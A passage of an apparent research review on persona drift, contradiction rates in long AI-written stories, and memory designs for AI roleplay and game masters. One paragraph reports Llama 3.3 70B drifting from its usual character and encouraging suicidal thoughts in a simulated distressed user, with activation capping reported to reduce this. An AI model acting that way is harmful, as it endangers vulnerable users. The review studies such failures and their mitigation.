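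These explanations are compatible. The persona's influence could weaken as the conversation grows, the default character could determine what replaces it, and each out-of-character reply could make another more likely. The pull towards the default character has the best support, because it appears in the words the models use, in their personality scores and in the comparison of OLMo before and after training.

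### Intervening inside the model

Lu and colleagues used their Assistant Axis to limit drift with a method they call activation capping. As the model writes, a program measures how far the model's activations lie along the axis. If the value leaves its normal range, the program moves it back to the edge of that range.

In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far from its usual character that it encouraged thoughts of suicide. Capping mitigated this, and Lu and colleagues report that it also reduced harmful and bizarre replies more generally without making the models less capable.

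Capping would probably do harm if applied unchanged to a game, because it keeps the model close to the Assistant, and Corrow is supposed to be far from it. A game designer would need to limit how far the model can move *towards* the Assistant while it plays him. Either version requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't usually give to customers who use their models over the internet.

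Jun and colleagues developed a method to strengthen villains, which changes the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. The model runs twice at each step, once with the full character profile and once with a version that leaves out the immoral parts. If *z* is a token's score with the full profile and *z*′ its score with the cleaned one, the new score is

*z* + (*z* − *z*′)

Suppose a threat scores 2 with the full profile and 1 with the cleaned one, while an apology scores 2.5 with the full profile and 3 with the cleaned one. The apology would normally win by 2.5 to 2, but with the new scores, the threat wins by 3 to 2.

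In scenes with mostly immoral characters, this raised fidelity from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral-Small. An instruction to stay in character helped Qwen3-8B much less, raising its overall score for these scenes by less than one point and lowering its score for scenes with mostly moral characters. The more faithful villains produced more unsafe content, but a safety model flagged fewer than 0.7% of their lines. The scenes had at most 18 turns, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would keep a villain menacing for 100 turns.

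### Scoring whole sessions

Judges who rate replies one at a time can miss some kinds of drift. *DynSess* gives the example of a character who ends every reply to a distressed user with a question. A judge who saw only one of these replies would find it caring and rate it highly. Over a whole session, though, the pattern is mechanical, and the character ignores how the user's mood is changing.

The benchmark's judge reads a complete session and marks which patterns from a list appear in it. The list includes good patterns and bad ones, such as gradual persona drift or repetitive loops. A formula starts from a neutral score, then adds points for each good pattern found and subtracts points for each bad one.

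To check the results, three professional annotators each held 50-turn conversations with five models playing eight characters, then rated the models. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of models in the same order as the annotators, which guessing would match half the time.

| What the annotators rated | Session judge | Best earlier method | Same judge, one turn at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
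| Interactive ability | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Human-likeness | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Role consistency | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Coherence with the conversation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Judging one turn at a time was much worse than guessing for interactive ability, as one would expect if the judge rewarded habits that annoy people over 50 turns. The evidence is weaker for role consistency, the measure closest to persona drift. Five models make only ten pairs, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.57 could easily be chance.

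The judge's agreement with the annotators was highest for sessions of about ten turns and slightly lower for much longer ones. Researchers measuring drift over 100 turns may therefore do better to score several shorter stretches and compare them, as Leins and colleagues did.

The judge also disagreed with human raters. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 4.35 and a small model trained for roleplay 4.28, while human raters gave Sonnet 3.24 and the small model 3.37. The researchers suggest that LLM judges favour writing that resembles their own, but that can't fully explain this result, because the judge was a Gemini model.

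### Characters who speak aloud

In a spoken game, both the voice and the words have to stay in character. *RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested nine systems on 310 roles in conversations that averaged 21.6 turns. Some systems process sound directly, while others convert speech to text, pass it to a language model and read the reply aloud. The simulated users referred back to earlier events and challenged the character's identity, knowledge and limits. Annotators wrote specific criteria for each turn, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked whether the reply met them. Its judgments agreed with human ones 94.6% of the time.

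The best system used Qwen3.5-27B with separate speech recognition and speech synthesis. It met 80.3% of the persona criteria, but its first persona failure came at turn 10.4 on average, about halfway through a typical conversation. These figures are consistent, since a system that independently met each of ten criteria with a probability of 80.3% would meet all ten in only 11% of conversations.

A system that failed at the same rate throughout a conversation would also fail early, so an early first failure alone isn't evidence of drift. To show drift, Wang and colleagues would have to compare failure rates on equally difficult turns early and late in the conversation. The average of turn 10.4 also counts a conversation without any failure as failing on its last turn, so the conversations that did contain a failure first failed even earlier on average.

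Systems with larger language models kept to their persona in words for longer, but their vocal emotion hardly improved. Between the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, the average first persona failure moved from turn 6.0 to turn 10.4, while the share of replies with a suitable vocal emotion rose only from 13.0% to 14.1%. No system did better than 14.7%, and a voice that expressed one of the benchmark's eight emotions at random would be right at least 12.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured vocal emotion with an automatic detector, which makes mistakes, but scores this close to chance suggest that the systems hardly matched their voices to the scene.

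The user's tone of voice may also affect how well a system keeps character. One system, PersonaPlex, met 50.6% of persona criteria when Wang and colleagues played it lines in a neutral voice, and 56.0% when they replayed the same lines in an angry voice. They report no margin of error for the difference, so it may be partly chance. If it is real, the innkeeper Corrow could stay in character better for an angry player than for a calm one who says the same words.

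## Contradiction counts in long generated stories

Players cause some of a game master's mistakes, as happened with the adversarial player in NCP-Bench. When a model writes a story alone, no player can mislead it, so any contradictions come from the model itself.

Human authors make such mistakes too, but probably less often. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) found that automatic detection flagged plot holes at least twice as often in stories by language models as in the human-written originals. Those models are now old, and plot holes include more than contradictions, which later studies count directly.

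### Counting errors in ConStory-Bench

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise. Others ask the model to continue an opening, expand an outline, or connect a given beginning and ending.

The benchmark sorts errors into five categories with 19 subtypes. The examples in the table are contradictions that its checker reported.

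| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | 6 | A box of donated books is labelled 1983, but the donation took place in the late 1970s |
| Characterisation | 4 | A narrator gives two different lengths for his years of hitchhiking |
| World and setting | 3 | An opera house is a forgotten ruin, then full of life |
| Facts and details | 3 | A man's blue eyes are later emerald |
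| Narration and style | 3 | The narration switches between first and third person within a paragraph |

The opera house contradiction may be a false alarm, because the lively night could have come before the building fell into ruin. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a deliberate surprise from a mistake.

The checker is an LLM judge, o4-mini. It first reads the story once per category and extracts passages that might conflict with others. In a story about the harbour inn, it might extract a sentence saying that Corrow carries the only key to the cellar, and a later one in which his daughter takes a spare key from a hook. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it quotes both passages, gives their positions and explains the conflict, so a person can check the finding without rereading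 the story.

Longer stories offer more chances for error. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore use consistency error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words:

density = errors ÷ (words ÷ 10,000)

A story with six errors in 9,000 words has a density of 6 ÷ 0.9, or about 6.67.

A story's error density depends on what counts as one error. According to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026), the benchmark's released code counts the subtypes that occur in a story rather than the individual contradictions. If four of the six contradictions were about people's appearance and two were about distances, the code would count two errors, for a density of 2.22. Wan and Chen report density both ways, as subtype density and instance density.

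### Results for models from 2025

A model's score is the average density of its stories. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Error density | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 5,091 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.54 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4 | 0.67 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
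| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Many models wrote far less than requested, so comparing raw error counts would have favored them.

Errors of fact and detail were the most common for most models, usually followed by errors of timeline and plot. These two categories made up about 85% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors. They mostly involve details that a fact ledger can record, such as names, ages and dates.

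Stories written from a bare premise had the highest density of contradictions for 21 of the 33 systems tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.67 on these stories and 0.39 when it continued an existing opening. This may be because a model given only a premise has to invent more details, which it can later contradict.

The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length, though far more regularly for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp than for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The distance between the two conflicting passages averaged 31% of the story for contradictions about geography, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story, but under 5% for slips in narrative perspective. A story of this size is about 12,000 tokens, which fits easily in a modern context window, so a lack of space can't explain the errors.

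Li, Guo and colleagues also conclude that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but their averages don't show this. Errors spread evenly over a story would have an average position of 50%, and the averages for all seven subtypes they list are lower, mostly between 34% and 41%. The checker seems to have found fewer errors late in the stories, even though there is more earlier text to contradict there. Perhaps the models write more consistent endings, but the checker may also miss more errors towards the end. In WSE-bench, by contrast, the risk of a contradiction seemed to rise as the story grew.

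Two small Qwen3 models were less certain of their next word in passages where they made errors. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, was 12% higher in those passages than in the stories as a whole for one model and 19% higher for the other. A writing system could use high entropy as a signal to check a passage. However, names, dates and numbers are harder to predict than the words that connect them, even when they are correct, and contradictions tend to involve such details. Comparing the errors with correct statements of the same kind would better test whether entropy helps detect errors.

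### How many errors the checker misses

To test the checker, Li, Guo and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker reported 622 errors, 550 of which were planted. It caught 55% of the planted errors, and 88% of its reports were correct. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the true densities are about 1.6 times those in the table, which would put GPT-5 at 0.18.

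Two professional web novelists found far fewer of the planted errors, roughly 15%. But they earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days, which left little time for close reading. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that the checker beats a careful human editor.

### Stories the length of a novel

A long roleplay campaign can run to many times the length of a ConStory-Bench story. Wan and Chen extended the benchmark to 100,000 words and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the judge, read complete stories by an early version of their own writing system. The judge's contradiction counts stopped rising in proportion to the length of the text.

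| Target length in words | Contradictions reported per story | Instance density |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

Stories five times as long produced only two and a half times as many reported contradictions. Wan and Chen conclude that a judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text, not that the system became more consistent as its stories grew. Counting subtypes makes the undercount worse, because a subtype that appears 20 times still counts once.

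They solve this by inserting a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words, which keeps the amount of text to be judged about the same at every length. The judge still reads the whole story, but it reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. The density is the number of reports divided by the length of this final section. For example, if Corrow's only key appears in chapter 2 of a 40-chapter novel, a spare key counts as a contradiction if it appears in chapter 39 but not if it appears in chapter 20. The only exception is abandoned plot threads, which the judge looks for throughout the story.

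Counting contradictions works only if the judge can detect a conflict with a fact from the beginning of the novel. To check this, Wan and Chen inserted 120 pairs of contradictory statements into stories, with the two statements in a pair up to about 101,000 words apart. The judge reported all 120 pairs. A weaker judge had found 93% of such pairs in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones, so the method depends on a strong judge. The inserted contradictions were blunt, and subtle ones are probably harder to find.

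False alarms are a bigger problem. Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed, and the judge flagged a contradiction of the targeted type in a quarter of them. It also listed each real contradiction under about four subtypes on average. An instance density of 8 therefore doesn't mean eight separate mistakes per 10,000 words.

Densities from different judges aren't comparable either. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote stories from a premise in a single call, its subtype density was 6.2 in Wan and Chen's test but 1.3 in another study that used the same type of prompt with o4-mini as the judge. The 1.3 comes from only five stories, but the difference is much larger than most of the differences between models in the ConStory-Bench table.

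### Tracking the state of the story

Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, writes a novel chapter by chapter. It first makes an outline, which it can't change later. Before each chapter, the model receives the outline and a written state of the story, but none of the earlier chapters. The state has three parts:

- **Characters:** where each one is, and what they want, know, own and feel.
- **Past events:** things that have happened, may matter later and aren't in the outline.
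- **Future requirements:** promises the story has made, such as a planted clue or a confrontation.

The model can search or reread earlier chapters and correct errors in them. After finishing a chapter, it updates the state by replacing the description of any character who has changed and removing the requirements it has met.

Wan and Chen compared this with direct generation, in which the model writes the whole story in one call, and with a rolling summary. With the rolling summary, the model writes from the same outline, but after each chapter it rewrites a free-text summary of the story so far. The table gives instance densities. Direct generation has no results beyond 10,000 words because the models couldn't reliably write more in one call.

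| Model | Words | Direct | Rolling summary | NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10,000 | 9.29 | 9.17 | 6.39 |
| | 20,000 | – | 10.92 | 8.35 |
| | 50,000 | – | 11.46 | 8.91 |
| | 100,000 | – | 11.82 | 7.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10,000 | 7.96 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| | 20,000 | – | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| | 50,000 | – | 9.10 | 7.69 |
| | 100,000 | – | 9.37 | 7.22 |

In 10,000-word stories, NSTAgent lowered contradiction density by 31% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 14% for GPT-5.6 Luna compared with direct generation. The rolling summary did just as well for Luna, so Luna's improvement probably came from the outline and chapter-by-chapter writing that both systems use. At 100,000 words, NSTAgent's contradiction density was 39% lower than the rolling summary's for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 23% lower for Luna.

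Contradiction density rose in every case between 10,000 and 20,000 words, but the writing did not necessarily get worse. The judge examined every chapter of the shortest stories, including the opening, where there was almost nothing to contradict, but only the end of the longer ones.

The rolling summary failed because the model repeatedly paraphrased it. In one 100,000-word story, a character's date of birth changed from 1961 to "approximately 1963" in the summary and to 6 February 1963 near the end of the story. NSTAgent kept birth years consistent by copying them from one description of a character to the next.

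The stored state can also preserve errors. In a shorter story, NSTAgent called a bishop Armitage in the first chapter and Haldane from the fifth. The model recorded the new name in the state, and the old one never reappeared. A program stores the state, but the model writes the entries, and nothing checks them against the earlier chapters. The model could have corrected the name with the correction tool, but it used that tool at most 2.3 times per story on average. NCP-Bench's fact ledger has the same weakness.

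### Checking scenes before accepting them

ConWriter, a system by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), is designed to catch such errors before they enter its memory. It writes one scene at a time and stores fixed material, such as the rules of the world, separately from facts that change.

Before each scene, ConWriter lists what must already be true, what must change and what must not happen. For a scene in which Ilse opens the cellar, the conditions might be that she already has the key, that the door ends up unlocked and that Corrow doesn't see her. The model writes a draft, and ConWriter checks it against these conditions and the rest of its memory. It also estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence, to decide which sentences to check more closely. If ConWriter finds a violation, the model rewrites the sentences responsible and ConWriter checks the scene again. A scene enters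 the story and updates the memory only after it passes.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested three models on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words, using the original checker. Each cell gives the error density for direct generation, then for ConWriter.

| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 → 0.04 | 0.41 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.16 |
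| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 → 0.13 | 0.64 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.03 |

At 12,000 words, ConWriter lowered the error density by 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus and by 59% for GPT-5.4-nano. These percentages are based on very few errors. Multiplying the densities by story length gives about 16 errors with direct generation and 8 with ConWriter for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 8 and 5 for Qwen3.5-Plus, and only 2 and 1 for GPT-5.4-nano. ConWriter's stories were also longer for Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.4-nano, so undercounting by the judge may have made its results look slightly better. The reduction for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the most convincing because it appears at all three lengths.

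Checking uses many more tokens than direct generation. In a sample of five stories per model, ConWriter used about 3 times as many tokens per story for Qwen3.5-Plus, 8 times as many for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 times as many for GPT-5.4-nano. A stronger model doesn't necessarily need fewer repairs. When GPT-5 received repeated corrections at 6,000 and 12,000 words, it often failed to fix the errors or broke the length requirement, and Li, Yang and colleagues report no ConWriter results for GPT-5 at those lengths.

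### From stories to games

Models contradict themselves even when they write alone, so a game master that resists pushy players better will still make some errors. The undercounting matters for games too, because a judge that reads a long campaign's transcript in one go will probably miss many contradictions. Ma and colleagues audit each reply as it appears, which avoids having to list all the contradictions at once.

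Contradiction densities from generated stories don't carry over to roleplay. In Li, Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.25 and 0.49 per 10,000 words with direct generation. With NCP-Bench's cooperative player, it had 1.2 fact conflicts per 100 turns, which is at least 0.8 per 10,000 words because each reply had at most 150 words. Playing with a person may well be harder than writing alone, but the studies used different judges, which could account for the whole gap.

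An author model also has an advantage over a game master because it decides what happens next. NSTAgent's state leaves out past events that are in the outline, which is safe as long as every chapter follows the outline. If a player burns down the inn in chapter 3, the outline no longer describes what happened, and the state would have to record everything. ConWriter would have to take its conditions from what the player just typed, and the player may want a change that the rules forbid.

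Story-writing systems can also revise their work. NSTAgent can correct a chapter it has already written, and ConWriter can leave out a scene that keeps failing its checks. An AI game master has to answer every turn, and the player has already read its earlier replies. It could still check a draft reply before sending it, but the player would have to wait longer.

Some memory methods for fiction may transfer more directly to roleplay. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes NarraWorld, a memory that keeps facts about the world separate from what each character believes. It made long stories more consistent, and the benefits extended to role-playing. In *Narrative World Model*, Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) built a memory for fiction writers that answers questions such as who knows a secret and when they learned it. It did this significantly better than a leading general-purpose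 memory for AI agents. A game master needs the same information to avoid telling Ilse too early who is in the cellar.

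## Experiments that compare memory designs

Designers have five main ways to carry the early turns of a game into a much later reply, and each can lose an event at a different point.

Suppose on turn 8 the innkeeper Corrow holds a bill upside down and asks Ilse to read it to him. He can't read, although nobody says so. On turn 300, Ilse slides him a note offering silver for the cellar key. Corrow should stare at it blankly or ask what it says.

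| Design | What the model receives on turn 300 | How the upside-down bill can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every turn so far | The model overlooks it among 300 turns |
| Rolling summary | A summary that a model keeps rewriting | An early version says only that Corrow and Ilse settled the bill |
| Retrieval of similar passages | Recent turns, plus the older passages most similar to the new input | The search returns earlier talk about silver and the key |
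| Layered memory | Recent events in full and older ones in brief, sometimes with a way to reopen them | The brief version leaves it out, so the model has no reason to reopen the scene |
| Tracked character state | A record of each character's traits, knowledge, relationships and mood | The record notes Corrow's bad temper that evening, but not that he can't read |

Retrieval keeps the original wording available but depends on search quality, according to *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026). Summaries can drop the order of events and small transitions.

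If the model no longer receives the original text, whatever the summary omits is gone. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this in terms of probabilities. Write *m* for the summary, *s* for a possible state of the world and *h* for a history that could have produced the summary. The model's belief about the world is then an average over all those histories:

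P(*s* | *m*) = Σₕ P(*h* | *m*) P(*s* | *h*)

If a model has only the summary "Corrow and Ilse settled the bill", and Corrow can read in nine out of ten histories that fit it, the model should assign a 90% probability that he can read the note.

Many systems combine memory designs. NCP-Bench gives its game masters the full history and a fact ledger, while AI Dungeon fits several kinds of memory into a limited token budget.

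### Knowing a fact and acting on it

To get Corrow's reaction right, a system has to store the fact that he can't read, retrieve it on turn 300, and use it in the reply. Many memory tests consist only of direct questions, such as "Can Corrow read?" A correct answer shows that the system stored the fact and can retrieve it when someone mentions reading, but Ilse's note contains no such hint.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested whether systems could both recall facts about a user and act on them. They gave 16 systems conversations with simulated users, averaging about 30,000 tokens per user. For each of 1,000 preferences or personal details, they asked a direct question and, in a separate session, set a task where the detail mattered. In their example of a failure, an assistant that has stored a user's peanut allergy recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. Even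 the best systems acted on no more than about two thirds of the details they could recall.

Recall itself depended on whether a detail had been stated directly or mentioned in passing, as the upside-down bill was. With the whole history in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99.3% of the details that users had stated directly but only 49.0% of those mentioned in passing during another task.

Mem0, which extracts short facts from a conversation and retrieves the relevant ones, mainly helped models act on details they could recall. With it, GPT-4o-mini acted on 54.6% of the details it recalled, up from 16.3%. Feng and colleagues then examined 722 cases where the model with Mem0 answered a direct question about a detail but failed to act on it. Adding the original passage to the prompt fixed 30.7% of these cases, which suggests that retrieval had failed. Stating the detail in a plain sentence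 fixed another 53.0%, so in those cases the model had not worked out what the passage implied. In the remaining 16.2%, the model did not act on the detail even when it was stated plainly.

Those tests involved personal assistants, but *We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in conversations with fictional characters. Its test has 511 direct questions and 310 situations where the reply should draw on shared history. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro received exactly the right memories, it answered 96.7% of the questions but used the memories in only 50.7% of the situations.

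The researchers' own system, MindMem, answered fewer questions (82.6%) but used the right memory more often (59.0%). It keeps notes on the character, the user and their relationship, with links to the original dialogue. Before each reply, a small model reads the notes, works out what the user probably needs, and passes this on with the relevant memories. When everything except the retrieval of similar passages was removed, the system used the right memory in 29.7% of the situations.

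These figures depend on an LLM judge that agreed with human annotators on 80% of a sample of such replies. The judge may also have marked good replies as failures when they did not need the memory. Still, in 64 of the 100 MindMem failures that Jia and colleagues inspected, the model writing the reply had received the memory, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed them.

### HiAgent and the ignored player

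HiAgent is a layered memory that Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed for agents with long tasks. The model sets a subgoal and keeps every action and result in full while working on it. Once it marks the subgoal complete, it replaces those details with a short summary, but it can retrieve the full record later. In the original tests of up to 30 steps, HiAgent raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate across five kinds of task from 21% to 42%. In text adventures, one of the five, average progress rose from 13.5% to 29.9%.

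Ma and colleagues later ran HiAgent on NCP-Bench with GPT-4o-mini. The same auditor, GPT-5.4-mini, checked the sessions with and without it.

| Result over 100 sessions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with HiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 22.16 | 30.05 |
| Plot progress | 16.6% | 15.7% |
| Ended in a fact conflict | 60% | 59% |
| Ended in a commitment conflict | 26% | 4% |
| Ended in a player-input conflict | 13% | 38% |
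| Reached turn 100 without a conflict | 3 | 3 |
| Satisfied every achievement commitment | 2 | 0 |

Fact conflicts fell from 2.7 to 2.0 per 100 turns, while player-input conflicts rose from 0.6 to 1.3. HiAgent's longer sessions therefore can't explain why the game master ignored more of the player's actions. The fall from two complete successes to none could easily be due to chance.

The improvement in commitments probably has little to do with storage, because NCP-Bench already lists the commitments in the game master's prompt. Working towards one subgoal at a time may have helped the model act on that list.

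Ma and colleagues suggest that HiAgent ignores players probably because its summaries make their concrete actions more abstract, so the model loses track of what they intend. They did not test this explanation. It is also incomplete, because a player-input conflict concerns the latest action, and HiAgent keeps the current subgoal in full. Summaries should cause trouble mainly when the latest action depends on an older one, for instance if a player's character goes back for a rope she hid several scenes ago.

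The subgoals are another possible cause. A game master whose subgoal is to lead Ilse to the letter may disregard a chair wedged under the cellar door handle as irrelevant. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that sets subgoals but keeps the details of earlier ones visible. Running that version on NCP-Bench would help separate the two explanations.

### Rereading the story

BOOKMARKS, a system by Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), keeps the whole story and searches it for what the current scene requires. Before each reply, the model names up to three useful topics, such as a character's current goals. For a new topic, the system reads the story from the beginning and takes notes. It also records how far it has read, so when the topic comes up again, it only needs to read what has happened since.

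With this search, a query about how Corrow deals with written messages could find the upside-down bill. A summary written on turn 8 could not have been tailored to that later query. But the model still has to generate the query.

Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on six works, including *A Game of Thrones* and *Fullmetal Alchemist*. The model predicted each character's next action, and GPT-4.1 compared the prediction with the original for emotion, intent, reasoning, stance and content. The model also answered 284 multiple-choice questions written for players of one of the works, the mystery game *Magical Girl Witch Trials*. The game came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The table shows the results for this game.

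| Memory | Match with the original action | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Current scene only | 38.1% | 35.2% |
| Retrieval of similar passages | 39.8% | 36.6% |
| Running summary of the character | 40.2% | 38.4% |
| Running summary in three parts | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| BOOKMARKS | 44.0% | 45.4% |

BOOKMARKS answered 129 questions correctly, compared with 112 for the three-part summary, but its accuracy was still low. Peng and colleagues' sample question has three options, and if the others do too, guessing would get about a third right. Even after the evidence is found, the model still has to deduce the answer from it.

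Giving the running summaries more space improved the predictions by less and less, and finally made them slightly worse, while allowing more bookmarks kept improving the predictions. Reusing old notes hardly affected quality, and without it the system would have written an estimated 8 to 33 times as many tokens.

The experiment is evidence that rereading works better than summaries and similarity search. None of the comparisons put the complete story in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether rereading is also better than including the full history when it fits in the context window.

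### Only what the character could know

A good search can make another error more likely, in which a character uses a true fact it has no way of knowing. *Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Inspector Lestrade confirming a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made when Lestrade wasn't there.

The REVERIEMEM system uses a novel to build a memory for each character. One layer holds first-person retellings of the scenes where the character was present. Another stores facts, each with a list of the characters who could know it. Characters are listed if they took part in the event, saw it, belong to an organisation that shares the information, or live in a world where it is common knowledge. A third layer holds examples of how the character speaks and behaves in different situations.

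When someone asks the character a question, the model recalls relevant scenes, then searches for missing details among the facts the character could know. If it finds no support for an answer, the character says they don't know.

The researchers also wrote KBF-QA, a set of 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them and should decline the other 1,944. If *a* is the accuracy on the first group and *r* the accuracy on the second, the combined score is

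4,386 ÷ (2,442/*a* + 1,944/*r*)

A system that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero. REVERIEMEM got 68.1% and 81.2%, for a combined score of 73.3%. All the systems in the table used GPT-5-mini.

| Memory | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| BookWorld, an earlier character system | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
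| REVERIEMEM | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| REVERIEMEM with every fact open to every character | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| REVERIEMEM with random lists of who knows what | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

Ordinary retrieval helped characters answer, but it also gave them facts they shouldn't have had. Giving every character access to every fact reduced both REVERIEMEM's correct answers and its refusals, perhaps because irrelevant facts crowded out useful ones.

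REVERIEMEM's lead over the other systems comes partly from the test's design. The same judgements about who could know a fact determine both what REVERIEMEM can search and which answer counts as correct. When the right response was to refuse, REVERIEMEM's search had already excluded the fact, while ordinary retrieval could still find it. The results show that accurate lists are valuable, but not that a system could keep them accurate. Tang, Zhang and colleagues checked the facts and lists against the novels. A game master would have to update the lists during play, for instance when Ilse overhears a conversation through a door.

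### Characters who should change

Memory can also lead an agent to portray a character as they used to be. In the television series *Friends*, Chandler Bing starts out joking about commitment and later becomes a trusting husband. A model that has him mock commitment in a marriage scene gets his voice right but his stage of life wrong. *PHASE-Tree* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a stale-state failure.

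PHASE-Tree stores a character's state in four parts. Identity holds facts that never change, such as name and backstory. Persona holds traits that change slowly, such as personality, habits and relationships. The other two parts record what the character has learned or decided in the current scene and how they currently feel.

After each episode, a language model proposes changes to the persona, and a program accepts only those with enough evidence. A change in personality or speaking style needs support from at least 16 episodes, including at least six highly significant events. A relationship can change after one such event. After an attribute changes, the program blocks further changes to it for a period.

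Under these rules, Corrow could trust Ilse as soon as she rescues his daughter, but he would stay surly with everyone else for much longer, and three unusually polite replies would not change his personality.

LongEvoRoleBench, the benchmark built to test the system, combines eight existing collections of dialogue. Four follow characters over a long period, in *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and *Harry Potter*. The model writes a character's next line, sometimes for a later season in which the character may have changed. GPT-4.1 rates how well the line fits the character and the conversation, and an embedding model measures its similarity to the original line. The table gives average scores on the four long collections for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

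| What the model received | Fits the character (1–5) | Fits the conversation (1–5) | Similarity to the original line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2.33 | 3.32 | 0.268 |
| Retrieved earlier lines | 2.40 | 3.29 | 0.273 |
| Fixed profile, rewritten by a language model | 2.99 | 3.47 | 0.275 |
| PHASE-Tree without updates | 2.90 | 3.33 | 0.271 |
| PHASE-Tree with persona updates | 2.89 | 3.36 | 0.271 |
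| PHASE-Tree with persona, scene and mood updates | 3.00 | 3.70 | 0.314 |

The complete system did best, but nearly all its improvement over the frozen version came from the notes on the current scene and mood, and almost none from the persona updates. This is weak support for tracking how a character grows over several seasons, which was the purpose of the benchmark. Perhaps few lines depend on such growth. A test limited to scenes that do, such as Chandler's marriage, would better measure the benefit of tracking it.

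The scene notes also come from a language model's analysis of dialogue that the small model had already received. As with MindMem, they may therefore help partly by interpreting the dialogue rather than by preserving information the small model would otherwise have lost.

### Several memories behind one decision

Some decisions depend on memories that support different choices. Suppose Ilse has rescued Corrow's daughter but has lied to him twice, and now asks him for the key. Retrieving the memories of the rescue and both lies doesn't settle what he would do.

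MemRole, by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), trains a model to reason about a character's memories before it replies. The model describes the situation, selects the relevant memories, works out how they affect the character, and then plans the response. Its memories cover only earlier scenes where the character was present, retold from that character's point of view. The researchers took the material from 75 novels and removed anything in the prompt that would give away the decision. Of the turns that drew on memory, 65% combined several memories.

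They trained versions of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on examples of this reasoning, then had the models learn from critiques of their own attempts. GPT-5.5 judged 200 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, based on novels the models had not trained on. Qwen3-32B's score for choosing and using memories rose from 45.9 to 73.0 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 73.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 65.9. But the trained Qwen3-32B scored 64.3 on overall roleplay quality, compared with Claude's 72.5.

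Instructions alone helped much less. When Li, Cheng and colleagues prompted the untrained Qwen3-32B to follow the same three steps, its memory score rose only to 51.6. In the trained 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out the step about memories cut a combined score for memory and reasoning from 54.8 to 44.7.

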